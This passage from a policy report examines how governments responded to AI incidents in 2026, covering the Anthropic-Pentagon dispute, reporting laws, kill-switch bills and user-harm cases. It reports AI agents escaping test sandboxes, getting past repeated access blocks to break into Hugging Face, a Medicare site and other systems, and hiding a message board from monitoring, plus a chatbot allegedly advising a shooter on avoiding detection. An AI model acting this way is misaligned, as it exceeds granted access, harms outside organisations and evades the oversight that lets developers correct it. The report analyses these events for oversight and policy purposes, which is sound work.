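2. If the company has no permitted ground for rejecting the order, it must fill it before other orders. The act protects it from claims for damages by customers whose orders it delays as a result.
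3. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

A $10,000 fine would mean nothing to a frontier developer, but the threat of prison could matter a great deal to its executives.

Whether the act applies to a safeguard depends on which one the government wants to remove. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. Removing only that limit would require no new engineering, since Anthropic would deliver the same model without the two clauses. The company could object that the act governs which customers come first and does not cover rewriting terms of use. Commerce's rules also let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. The government could reply that Anthropic had negotiated special terms for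 the military and so had no regular ones.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend. A retrained model is arguably a new product, which Anthropic could decline to supply, and the company could also raise a First Amendment objection. In March 2020, Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators, but this is only a partial precedent because the company was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order in court.

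A forced order would also have made the Pentagon's stated problem worse. Michael later argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude, and under a forced order the same engineers would have been building that version against their will. This may be one reason Hegseth chose to exclude the company, although the court record contains no explanation for the choice.

### Control without ownership

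Some writers expect governments to gain control of frontier developers gradually, without nationalising them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build human-level AI. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that depend on the state. The same year, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called a similar process "soft nationalization". They expected officials to combine many smaller powers, such as contracts, security requirements and export rules, because a full takeover would be slow and costly.

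Governments can also take equity in companies they depend on. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The previous month, the Pentagon had agreed to become the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and had guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. Officials justified both investments by the country's need for a secure domestic supply. No demand for a stake appears in the court record of Anthropic's case.

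Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thinks the government should have this kind of control and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a "mission-critical" supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. His argument is weaker for Anthropic because the court record shows that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

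The main objection to state control is that it would concentrate too much power. The researcher Rose Hadshar argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single government-led effort would remove the checks that competing companies place on one another and on the state, while its security benefits are uncertain. Gradual control could create a milder version of the same problem. If every supplier must accept all lawful uses, only the law and the government's own restraint still limit military AI, and Amodei objected that surveillance law had not kept up.

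The Anthropic dispute only partly supports the gradual theory. The Pentagon used a contract to seek control, and Henderson's dissent describes how that could work on any contractor. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions, won most of its case in San Francisco and went public while still excluded from Pentagon work. A developer that got most of its income from the government would have found it harder to hold out. The theory may therefore describe traditional defence companies better than AI developers with large private markets.

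### When dependence is the legal trigger

Financial regulators in the UK and EU supervise technology companies because banks depend on them. The regulators do not need to show that a company has done anything wrong.

| | UK critical third parties regime | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | 1 January 2025 | 17 January 2025 |
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European financial supervisory authorities |
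| Test | Whether failure or disruption of the service could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system | How much damage a failure would do, how important the customers are, how far they rely on the supplier, and how easily they could replace it |
| What supervisors can do | Demand information, commission expert reviews and give directions | Demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations |
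| Strongest sanction | Restricting or banning the supplier's services to financial firms | Daily penalties for obstructing oversight; as a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the service |

The daily EU penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

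How easily customers could replace the supplier is an explicit criterion in the EU's test. The same consideration seems to have affected officials' treatment of Anthropic, but EU designation has very different consequences. A designated supplier must show that its service is reliable and that it can handle a failure. Neither regime lets supervisors dictate what banks may use the service for, or order a developer to remove a model's safeguards.

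The Pentagon's better arguments against Anthropic were also about reliability. It feared that an update might change Claude's behaviour or that the model might refuse a task at a critical moment. A supervisor would normally respond to such fears with advance testing, notice of changes and a plan for switching suppliers. The Pentagon already tested each new version of Claude before using it, and Lin found no sign in the record that it had considered anything less intrusive than exclusion.

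So far these regimes have barely applied to companies in their role as AI developers. The EU authorities named their first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The UK Treasury had designated no suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators may therefore supervise Amazon, which supplies the computers, but not Anthropic, which supplies the model.

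## What did governments do after AI agents entered outside systems?

Governments mostly responded by asking for information. In 2026, AI agents from several American developers broke into or probed other organisations' systems, including an Australian government website. Legislators opened inquiries, the European Commission demanded information and the White House obtained voluntary promises, but no authority appears to have suspended a model because of these incidents. Developers stopped far more work voluntarily than under government orders.

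An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A boundary incident occurs when an AI system acts outside the systems or permissions its operator gave it.

### What the agents entered

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, when agents running on those models got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data, products or services. But the agents had also broken into OpenAI's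 internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore excludes the earlier weeks when, according to Axios, OpenAI had already seen warning signs, and it can't be used to determine whether the company should have stopped the test sooner.

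The Australian incident happened earlier but became known later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials are not aware that it accessed any personal Medicare information, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*.

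OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. The company does not appear to have said that the agents got into any of the sites.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations from a partner's test environment, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, but the company has attracted much less official attention.

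The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment. Those tests had no victims, but they suggest that the behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's test environment.

### How long each response took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the authorities or the public | First known government act | Step on the severity scale |
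|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare site | 18 June | Not public | 10 September, to the Australian government | Hearings | 2 |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | White House "monitoring" on 23 July, then a Senate inquiry on 10 September | None, then 2 |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Not public | 30 July, to the public | Formal questions from the European Commission, by November | 4 |
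| Meta models, outside systems | Not public | Not public | By 26 August, to the public | None known | None |
| OpenAI agents, US government sites | Summer | Not public | By 25 September, to the public | None known for this incident alone | None |

In the Medicare case, the agent entered the site on June 18 and OpenAI told the government on September 10, 84 days later. That is the longest the company could have delayed, because it isn't public when its staff found out. OpenAI may have reported the access almost at once if staff discovered it in September while checking old records, but if they knew in June, they left a foreign government uninformed for the whole period.

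OpenAI was slow to act on the Hugging Face breach mostly because it took so long to detect what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company that day but didn't realise that its own agents had caused the breach until 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It told the public the next day, when the agents' activity was already more than a week old. The models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

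A reporting law cannot help with an incident that the developer has not noticed. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the attack on its own, so the developer was not the only source of information. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have been the only source.

### Responses in the United States

Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It had done so by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* names the agency as the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, a statement that would make a criminal case harder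 to bring.

Delangue asked OpenAI directly to release complete records of the agents' activity and to give $100 million in computing resources to improve the Hugging Face community's defences, according to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). A victim that wants help and information from a developer has less reason to press the government for a shutdown.

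The White House said on 23 July that it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). This did not change anything OpenAI was doing, so it doesn't count as an intervention.

On 10 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about AI's threat to human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The break-in was his stated reason, but OpenAI had admitted responsibility 51 days earlier. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic, two days before the inquiry, may better explain the timing.

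The inquiry does not appear to have produced published findings. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so Democrats may pursue the inquiry once they control the Senate's committees in January.

It is unclear whether the Federal Trade Commission began its investigation in response to the summer's break-ins. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, after the break-ins, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure can't have triggered it, although investigators could have added the incident later. The FTC has not announced any result.

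The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed government sites. The accord promises controls and outside audits that could expose a badly isolated test environment, but it gives officials no power to stop a test. In October, the new Super Intelligence Force asked developers to report incidents. This request addresses the break-ins more directly than the accord does, because officials had learned about several of them only when companies chose to disclose them. The accord and the request followed several months of incidents and public appeals from the laboratories, so neither has a single clear trigger.

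Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California AI laws on September 9. The break-ins may have won votes for these laws but probably did not inspire them, because California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, and even the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April. The state's November proposals for handling AI emergencies are more likely to be a response to the break-ins.

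### Responses elsewhere

The Medicare incident led to hearings in Australia, but apparently not to any order or penalty against OpenAI. Australia has no general AI statute like the EU's, so lawyers at Sparke Helmore have examined how its criminal and privacy laws might apply when AI gains unauthorised access to data. Privacy law is a weak basis for a penalty if the agent reached no personal information.

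The European Commission took the strongest known action when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, the fourth step on the severity scale. If the Commission opens the proceedings it is reportedly preparing, the EU will be the first authority to treat boundary incidents as possible breaches of a law on frontier models. The Commission could ask questions without a European victim because the AI Act's duties apply to any leading model available in Europe.

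On 25 September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel might help if one country's AI agents entered the other's systems and officials feared a deliberate attack. However, it does not require anything of developers, and neither government appears to have announced using it by the start of December. Trade and military matters were also on the agenda, so the channel can't be attributed to the summer's break-ins alone.

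### Did developers report the incidents as the law requires?

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State regulators | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
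| EU AI Act | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | The AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025 |

The Commission confirmed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents under the EU rules, but it is not public which incidents they reported or when. Both companies had signed the code, so if OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 20 July, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The Commission could not yet impose fines then.

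In California, neither the companies nor the state appears to have said whether anyone filed a report. SB 53 requires a developer to report only a "critical safety incident", within 15 days, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or in the Medicare case.

Another part of the definition might apply. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fortune describes the agents' message board at Hugging Face as secret, and a prosecutor could argue that hiding it from OpenAI was deceptive. The act exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. OpenAI could answer that the agents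 were using whatever channel they found. Unless a court takes up the question, it is doubtful that California law required OpenAI to report the July break-in.

Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. These may show whether developers reported anything, but readers might not be able to identify the incident.

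New York's law came too late to cover any of the 2026 incidents. Even a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the public the day after it made the connection. The deadline could have made a large difference in the Medicare case if OpenAI knew about the access before September.

### The bills that followed, and what would trigger them

Members of Congress had begun writing laws on AI incidents before the public knew about the break-ins. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June. The agent had entered the Medicare site a week earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known. Two broader bills followed on 23 July.

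| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 7 days | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if lives are at imminent risk |
| What would permit an emergency order | No such power described | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who could issue the order | – | The homeland security secretary | The commerce secretary |
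| How long the order could last | – | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional; 90 if final, and renewable |
| Highest fine for defying it | – | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |

Moran's June bill would cover models that try to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and model abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would give officials information sooner, but they would need another law to act on it.

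Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, although *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a press account reposted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The break-in was therefore a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible, harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. It drew attention to a proposal that its sponsors had already written.

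The bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to restrict or shut down their most expensive models. Four kinds of event would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to use them:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
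- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the bill might not have applied to the incident that made it famous. A regulator could argue that the incident wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "structured testing", and OpenAI would have had a serious argument that its evaluation qualified.

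Another reason the fourth kind of event fits the break-ins awkwardly is that the agents seem to have pursued roughly the intended goals by forbidden means. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on a hacking test, and wanted the agent in Australia to find information about medicine spending. The bill's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission, which might cover the break-ins, but a rule about unauthorised access would cover them more clearly.

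Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might meet the minimum federal standard and stop competing to be safer. The July timeline partly supports his doubt about speed, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But Axios reports that the agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment on 19 July, so a shutdown that day might still have prevented further trouble.

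A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The developer could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, built the **FRONTIER Act** from part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, a change that *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes in light of that week's events. The text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors could have changed the deadline at the last minute, but they might equally have copied New York's.

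The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report on any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. It would exempt some tests from its rule on deceptive models, but not from its rule on loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. However, the bill's definitions do not include "loss of control", so the same argument about goals and means could arise.

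An emergency order would require the commerce secretary to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. None of the 2026 break-ins came close to causing that much harm, though officials could argue about what a similar attack on a hospital or power company might do. A boundary incident would therefore reliably trigger a report under this bill, but would rarely lead to a suspension.

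The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that officials could restrict internal use and development as well as release. This matters because the July attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, Commerce would have had to either defend its order to Anthropic purely as a control on foreign access or use the new procedure.

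The bill as introduced would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier-model incidents and audits. It went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by 9 September. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. All three bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first.

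In November, more than two dozen House members also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran among its leaders. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on a response. The caucus can't compel a company to provide information, so it too will depend on what developers choose to disclose.

### What the companies stopped themselves

The developers' own pauses went further than anything officials ordered.

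- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August.
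- Meta delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, Mark Zuckerberg said in September.
- By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

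Most of these pauses would rank as suspensions, the sixth step on the severity scale, if a government had ordered them. But the companies decided what to stop and when to restart, and they could keep running whatever they considered safe. No authority appears to have checked that they carried out the pauses.

Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to the earlier probing of US government sites. In either case, the 20 September incident happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, which suggests that the changes made in August were not enough.

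OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem. Work would pause automatically if nobody resolved the problem. CyberScoop reports that the company would also apply its safety benchmarks to models it does not release.

The pauses, like the limits OpenAI placed on GPT-6 Astra, may have made government action unnecessary, or fear of government action may have prompted them. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prevent its agents from attacking other businesses, including the risk of lawsuits.

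### Were these just engineering failures?

Some experts think calling the AI "rogue" misdescribes what happened. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as arguing that the models were doing an assigned task with access that people had given them. She blamed a faulty reward system and a poor understanding of the limits of sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing. Shah reports that other security experts blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate the test fully. Thierer also described a system that found vulnerabilities because someone had directed it to.

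The Hugging Face case strongly supports this view. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their hacking ability. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

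Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many incidents in a widely used service. Suppose an agent compromised an outside system once in every 1,000 test runs, and normal settings reduced that to once in 100,000. A service that handled 10 million comparable tasks a day would still produce 100 incidents daily. OpenAI has not published a rate for ordinary use, but the real number could be far lower because most users never ask for anything like a hacking test.

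The Medicare case fits the engineering explanation less well. The agent was researching public spending, a task much closer to what a customer might ask for, and it still got past repeated blocks. It is not public which safeguards were active, but the task gave the agent no obvious reason to hack.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group, points out that the models caused harm without anyone misusing them. He and Theo Bearman, a former British AI official, conclude that governments need to see what companies are doing with models before release. Their conclusion is compatible with Khlaaf's account. If poor isolation caused the break-ins, rules for tests and internal use would address the cause, while a law that excludes structured testing would largely fail to address it.

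### Why did a jailbreak lead to a suspension when break-ins did not?

Commerce forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within about a day of Amazon's warning about the June jailbreak, even though the jailbreak had no known victim. No official did anything comparable after agents attacked Hugging Face, a government website and at least three other organisations.

Legal powers explain part of the difference. Fable 5 was on sale worldwide, and export controls let Commerce restrict foreign access immediately. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran mainly on an OpenAI research model that had no customers. But Commerce's June letter had also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's models. On the same legal theory, Commerce could have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from using the research model, which might well have disrupted OpenAI's work.

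When officials learned of the danger in June, it also looked ongoing, because the model was still available to anyone who might use the jailbreak. By the time OpenAI admitted responsibility in July, Hugging Face had ended the attack and OpenAI was revoking credentials. Officials could reasonably treat that incident as over, although this became harder to believe as more cases emerged in September.

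Anthropic's bad relations with the administration don't explain the contrast well. In July, the company disclosed that Mythos 5, one of the two models Commerce had withdrawn in June, had been involved in a real break-in. Commerce issued no new order, although the break-in was arguably worse than the event that led to the June withdrawal. But relations may have improved after June, when Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Officials may also have heard about the incidents privately under that agreement and been satisfied with the company's response.

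The most important difference is probably how the developers behaved. In June, Anthropic kept its models online after officials asked it to withdraw them. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened, invited some outside scrutiny and stopped some of their own work. Neither company is known to have refused an official request to halt a test or training run. If one did so after an incident with a real victim, the government's response would show much more clearly whether governments are reluctant to suspend models over break-ins or have not needed to.

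## Do harms to users bring faster orders than frontier risks do?

Harms to users have brought fast orders in some countries, mainly where an authority already had the power to stop a service at once. Italy halted ChatGPT ten days after a data leak in 2023, and Indonesia blocked Grok within about two weeks of reports that people were using it to make sexual images of women and children. But after a mass shooting in Canada and teenage suicides in the United States, officials wrote letters, held talks and demanded information while the chatbots stayed online. The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was faster than either suspension and involved no known victim.

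Laws on privacy, illegal images and consumer protection existed long before chatbots. If visible victims and an existing law make governments act quickly, the effect should be easiest to see in cases that fall under these laws.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI called the number of affected users "extremely low", as Clifford Chance (2023) reports.

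The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March its president used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy, according to Liguori and Foco (2023).

Most of the order concerned faults unrelated to the leak. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had launched on 30 November 2022, 120 days before the order. If the faults dated from the launch, the regulator did not act on them until the leak put ChatGPT in the news for a privacy failure. This is fairly good evidence that the leak triggered the order, although Liguori and Foco also mention months of heavy media coverage, which might eventually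 have led to an inquiry.

OpenAI's executives met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven. Those seven included a privacy notice, ways to object to training, and an age check. None of the nine dealt with the kind of security flaw that had caused the leak. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven, and the service returned.

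In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the leak, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland.

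The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. It also notes that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures. The Garante could therefore probably suspend a chatbot quickly, even if it could not later fine the company.

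### The sexualised images made with Grok

Reports emerged in late 2025 that people were using Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, to undress people in photographs, including children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In response, India's IT ministry ordered X on 2 January 2026 to review Grok and report back within 72 hours, or risk losing its legal immunity for what users post.

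Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the same weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). They were the first countries to block it. Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation for online services, and Malaysia on its communications law. Malaysia's regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI, and that in their replies the companies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards.

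If the first reports appeared in the last week of December, India issued its order 2 to 8 days later and Indonesia imposed its block 10 to 16 days later.

The United Kingdom had a statute that fitted the harm well, but its process was slower. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before it makes a final decision. It can then require changes or impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It needs a court order to make internet providers block a site.

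X began changing Grok before any country blocked it, so the blocks cannot explain its first change. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, which Downing Street said turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating. By that week, so many governments were pressing X that its second change cannot be credited to any one of them.

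California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok on 8 January and opened a formal investigation later that month.

The British Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers brought the offence into force only in February 2026, after the scandal. The EU amended its AI Act in July to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to National Law Review. The Commission's draft amendments from November 2025 had no such ban, so the scandal was probably one reason for adding it.

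### Canada's response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company had not told the police because it saw no credible or imminent planning, according to the *Lethbridge Herald*'s *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).

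Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa. Ministers met them on 24 February and were disappointed that the staff had offered no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026).

Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent Solomon a letter promising direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done (O'Leary, 2026). She also described looser criteria for reporting users. OpenAI now accepted that someone might be dangerous without having discussed a target, means and timing with the chatbot, and said it would report the banned account if it were discovered today. The company had started revising these criteria months earlier, so the meeting does not explain the whole change. Even so, OpenAI made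 concrete promises within six days of the news report, in response to an informal request.

No binding safety order followed. Solomon said on 30 April that the government would wait for more information from OpenAI before regulating, because "hard cases make bad laws" (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest, which can only make recommendations, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute began reviewing OpenAI's practices. Police used legal powers to obtain records from online platforms, but only to investigate the shooting. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California (Bruno, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, 2026).

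Three days later, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and had advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again, as Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* recounts. The main complaint had been that OpenAI missed a warning, but the company was now accused of something much more serious, supplying a product that helped the killer. No court has ruled on these claims.

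British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). In the same article, law professor Robert Diab said existing offences would be enough once Parliament passed Bill C-34.

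The government had introduced that bill on 10 June. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and have a plan for conversations about suicide or violence, and would create a regulator to enforce these duties. It would probably cover ChatGPT, although Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds one part of the definition uncertain: whether a system can "simulate a sustained human-like relationship".

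The bill may not settle the issue the shooting raised. Bruno asks who should decide when a company must alert the police, and warns that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm officers. But the duty he describes in the bill is to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct the user to human help, not to report dangerous ones to the police.

On 1 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, where members argued over censorship, according to Head Topics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). That was 284 days after the *Wall Street Journal* report.

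### Chatbots and minors in the United States

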